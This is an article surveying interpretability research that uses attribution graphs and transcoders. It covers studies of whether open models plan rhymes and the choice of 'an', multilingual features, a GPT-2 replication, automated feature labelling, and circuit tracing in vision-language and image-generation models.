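Other graphs are harder to interpret. Models seem to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with features for "-ent" itself. The overview doesn't settle whether the model adds up such rough clues or the transcoder has split one precise feature into several imprecise ones.

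### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Several groups have looked for the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku's couplet. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model plans a word:

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of the word that causes it to write the word at least two tokens later.
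- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write other words that prepare for the planned one.

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas" and already has an "Austin" feature active at "Texas". If removing the feature stops the model from later writing "Austin", the model meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the feature also helps produce the word "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

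The researchers started with a task that needs very little planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". They used per-layer transcoders to trace five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Qwen3 models | Choice of "an" where it is correct | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never, they always choose "a" | Seldom active |
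| 4B and 8B | Sometimes, more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model is wrong than when it is right |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Many active whether it is right or wrong |

In the 14B model's graph, "accountant" features activate features for saying "an". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned words, models that had correctly chosen "an" did worse. When they multiplied these features by five in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a", it chose "an" much more often, but multiplying random features didn't help. Neither switching off the planned-word features nor multiplying them had much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is far more common in English and a model can choose it without planning.

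An "accountant" feature might raise the logit for "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again but froze all the others. The effects were much weaker, so the features for saying "an" seem to matter too.

Models also had to choose between "is" and "are" before writing a number they needed to calculate. The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

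### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Rhyming couplets need planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen3 results on them are mostly negative. The 14B model rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets. Its graphs show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Late in that line, features for approaching the end of a line of poetry become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line. This brings in features for the rhyming sound, which promote a rhyming word.

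Hanna and Ameisen tested for forward and backward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding those of another couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without this change, then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce that rhyme when completing the line written under steering, but it was about equally likely to do so with either line.

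The models showed hints of planning over short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, a feature such as "say night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers added such features while the models continued simple stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word, though the results depended on the strength of the added features.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a much more positive conclusion. They criticise the Haiku evidence as a few persuasive examples from one closed model. Their study covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and needs no transcoders. They average a model's activations over many first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then add the difference at a single token, either the last word of the first line or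 the line break after it.

Steering reliably changed the rhyme and could also change the words before it. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers conclude that planning is universal and present in models from a billion parameters up.

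Part of the evidence for planning comes from a test that removes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model fill in the missing word. All the models picked a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. A model that doesn't plan might also pass, because it could keep writing until a rhyming word fits and end the line there.

The position where steering works also matters. Changing the last word of the first line is similar to giving the model a different line to rhyme with, so it would also affect a model that only looks up the rhyme when the rhyme is needed. In Haiku, the interventions worked at the line break, where the model had already chosen candidate words.

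In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui compare two positions, the line break and the token after it. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probes predicted the rhyme much better at the line break than at the next token.

To test whether the models use this information, they then ran each model on two couplets with different rhymes and copied the activations at one position from one run into the other. In Gemma 3 27B, copying the last word's activations in early layers changed the rhyme, but this stopped working around layer 30. Around the same layer, copying the line break's activations began to work, producing the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, copying the line break's activations had almost no effect at any layer,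 while copying the last word's worked throughout. The smaller models they tested behaved the same way.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, but the contrast with the other models is still clear. Size alone doesn't explain the contrast, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

Ma and Rui traced Gemma's switch to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing what these heads carry from the last word produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing everything at the line break. Replacing what any single head carries had no measurable effect.

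The studies disagree more about what counts as planning than about the facts. Researchers can steer many open models to a new rhyme from the end of the first line. Of the models that Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma 3 27B relies on the line break as Haiku does, and they didn't test whether it also prepares its wording for the rhyme. The evidence that open models prepare their wording this way, as Haiku does, is weak.

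### Shared features without English

The multilingual findings have held up better. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English in the training data from 90% down to 20%, where all five languages had equal shares. Anthropic's researchers couldn't vary this in Haiku. They trained each model's CLT on equal amounts of all five languages so that it wouldn't favour English.

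To measure how multilingual a feature is, they count the texts in each language on which it is active and turn the counts into shares p. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

score = −Σ p log p / log 5

A feature active only on French texts scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. One whose activity is split evenly between French and German scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

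In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. This agrees with the overlap that Anthropic measured in Haiku, and the pattern was similar for every share of English. Llama 3.2 1B also showed the pattern, but the models with only four layers did not.

The researchers also trained a 12-layer model on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English. Its scores rose and fell in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so shared features don't require English as a common language. The researchers call these features a fundamental property of the architecture, which seems too strong a claim to base on one small model without English. They also found that other languages shared more features with English as the proportion of English in the training data rose, so the data matter too.

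Harrasse and colleagues explain how a model picks its output language somewhat differently from Anthropic. In Haiku, features that respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language helped determine the language of the answer. Harrasse and colleagues found similar early features on only some prompts. They attribute the choice mainly to a few features in the last layers, each active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in its language. When they swapped these features for those of another language, words in the new language rose in the model's ranking. The swap worked less cleanly than the one in Haiku, because getting the right word usually took further changes or a search for the right strength.

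They also found that the dominant training language has fewer of these always-active features than other languages do. They take this as support for Anthropic's idea that English is a default that needs less of a signal, though this evidence, like Anthropic's own, is indirect.

Models trained on equal amounts of each language still did better in English. The graphs suggest that the tokenizer is partly responsible. It often splits Arabic words into small fragments, and the first few layers have to reassemble them before the model can use their meaning. The tokenizer was also trained on equal amounts of each language, so balancing the data didn't remove the problem.

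### A mechanism that researchers already knew

Unlike these studies, Goodfire's replication had a known answer against which to check its graphs. When GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it should produce a number above 11. Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads and MLP layers do this. Goodfire trained CLTs on GPT-2 and tried to find the mechanism from the graph.

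Lindsey and colleagues report that the CLTs produced relevant, interpretable features without special adjustments. One feature is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. It suppresses numbers below 11 and promotes larger ones. Other features promote large numbers whatever the first year is. This works well for 1711, since 88 of the 100 possible endings are above 11, but for 1790 only nine endings would be correct. Another feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which seems to have no use in this task.

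The mechanism found in the earlier study applied to the whole task, while some of the CLT's features in this graph each cover a narrow range of years. According to the overview, this is probably a result of training transcoders to be sparse. A researcher who looked only at the graph for 1711 would therefore find several parts of the mechanism but could miss the general rule. Comparing graphs for many different years might reveal it.

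The overview also compares CLTs with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2. With roughly equal numbers of parameters, the CLTs generally had better replacement scores, though not dramatically better. This supports Ameisen and colleagues' preference for CLTs, although skipping steps also raises the score.

The overview reports that leaving the training tokens unshuffled made training less stable but had little effect on the final transcoders, which differs from what Ameisen and colleagues found. The two groups trained on different models, so both findings may be right.

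In one attempt to improve the graphs, the researchers trained a set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs got slightly worse, with the replacement score dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

### What Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath think the graphs are for

In a joint position on the method, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath, who helped write the overview, compare the study of AI models to biology, where different questions need different tools. They say much of what researchers know about language models came from simply observing behaviour, including that written reasoning can be unfaithful. They see a need to look inside a model when its behaviour leaves a question open, such as whether it really plans or only appears to.

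These researchers think attribution graphs are useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses that nobody would have guessed. The hypotheses then have to be tested with interventions or with methods aimed at a specific claim, such as probes. They also think the existing tools are good enough to answer many important questions, and want the field to spend more of its effort using them.

The work on rhyming fits this division of labour. Maar's and Ma's groups tested an idea that came from Haiku's graphs, using methods that need much less compute than a CLT.

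Nanda and Lindsey list other possible sources of hypotheses. A language model might guess how a task is done, or an automated agent might try many prompts and study the answers. They suggest measuring how long researchers take with each tool to correctly explain a surprising behaviour. This would test the graphs more fairly than a collection of successful cases, because it would count the time spent on failures.

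### Labelling features by rule

Much of that time goes into labelling and grouping features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. They automate this work for Gemma 2 2B using a public CLT.

Their program has a language model write four or five short "probe" prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. It records where each feature is most active across these probes, then applies fixed rules to label and group the features. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" gets the label "Texas". One feature in the Dallas graph peaks on "is", which is little help in working out its role. On the probes, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time shortly before the word "capital", so the program labels it "say capital". The program then groups features that have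 the same kind of role and the same label. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can see why a feature is in its group and correct the grouping.

For the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. Influence passing through these groups gave a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-labelled graph on Neuronpedia used 21 features in five groups and scored 0.30. The automatic version covers more of the computation, but a reader has far more features to check.

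To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one city, state and capital, and amplified those for another. They let the attention patterns change, which makes the test more realistic than one with frozen attention. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states. The human groups for Dallas did so for 38, and random features for none. Human groups were available only for Dallas, so the automatic and human tests both used the program's groups for the other state.

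The researchers then used the same rules on three other kinds of question:

| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

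The random sets had as many features in each layer as the labelled groups. The labelled groups also did better than features chosen only for their influence in the graph, so the labels add something beyond influence.

The percentages are best-case results because the researchers tried different combinations of groups for each pair and, if the first strength failed, searched for a better one. Changing all three groups together was the best choice for only 15% of the state pairs. A user who made a single attempt would succeed less often.

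In three of the four sets, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the intended new answer. This is direct evidence that suppressing the original answer is a poor test of whether a group is correct.

All four question types require two steps of factual recall in English, so it is unknown whether the rules would work for poems or refusals. The researchers refined the rules on pilot graphs but did not measure how much the results depend on the exact thresholds.

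### Tracing a model that reads images

Two groups have extended the method beyond text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 layers on a mixture of images and text, which took about 60 hours on eight H100s.

The model turns each image into 256 tokens, which are much harder to label than words. A researcher can read the text on which a feature is active, but an image token doesn't correspond neatly to one part of the picture. The researchers made heat maps of where the image encoder attends, but these sometimes missed the relevant region. Computing one graph took 20 minutes, while collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features took 20 H100 hours.

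They report that features combining what something looks like with what it means appear only from about layer 20. When the model was shown an image of "1+2", its middle layers contained visual features for the numeral 3, which suggests that it does part of the sum visually. They also studied why the model says a hand with six fingers has five. In the graph, strong features for an ordinary hand promote "five" and outweigh the features for counting.

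The evidence for these accounts is limited. In one test, the researchers suppressed visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, and the output changed to Earth-related words. But they intervened on a version of Gemma with the transcoders in place of its MLPs, not on the original model, so a successful change mainly confirms how that version works. They also judged the results by inspection and acknowledge that the manual work made quantitative evaluation difficult.

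### Tracing a model that draws them

*DifFRACT* has stronger tests. It traces FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into an image in four steps. The model keeps separate residual streams for the prompt and the image, which exchange information through attention. Each graph explains why one feature is active at one step, not how the model produces the whole image.

Across 20 examples, the text stream's share of the influence fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. Interventions supported this, as suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72% of the pictures when done during the first two steps and from none when done during the last two. Earlier researchers had found by other methods that such models rely on the prompt mainly at the start, so this is another case where the graphs recover a known result.

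The researchers also used the graphs to correct a fault in which the model often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph, features for things that are usually red promote a "red" feature, despite the request for white. The researchers suppressed the "red" feature together with three others, and compared different ways of choosing those three. An annotator judged 240 pictures per method without knowing which method had produced each picture.

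| How the three other features were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over the next best method on colour is not statistically significant. The graph's features did less damage to the object, and nearly all the damage they did was on one prompt, a blue strawberry, where the object was lost in all 30 pictures. The simpler method needs only a record of which features are active together, and on this model the graph was modestly more precise. The gap was larger on two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, though a vision-language model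 judged those results.

The researchers inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. Even the graphs they kept were missing much of the computation. On average, the identified features supplied only 46% of a target feature's input in the image stream, compared with 84% in the text stream.
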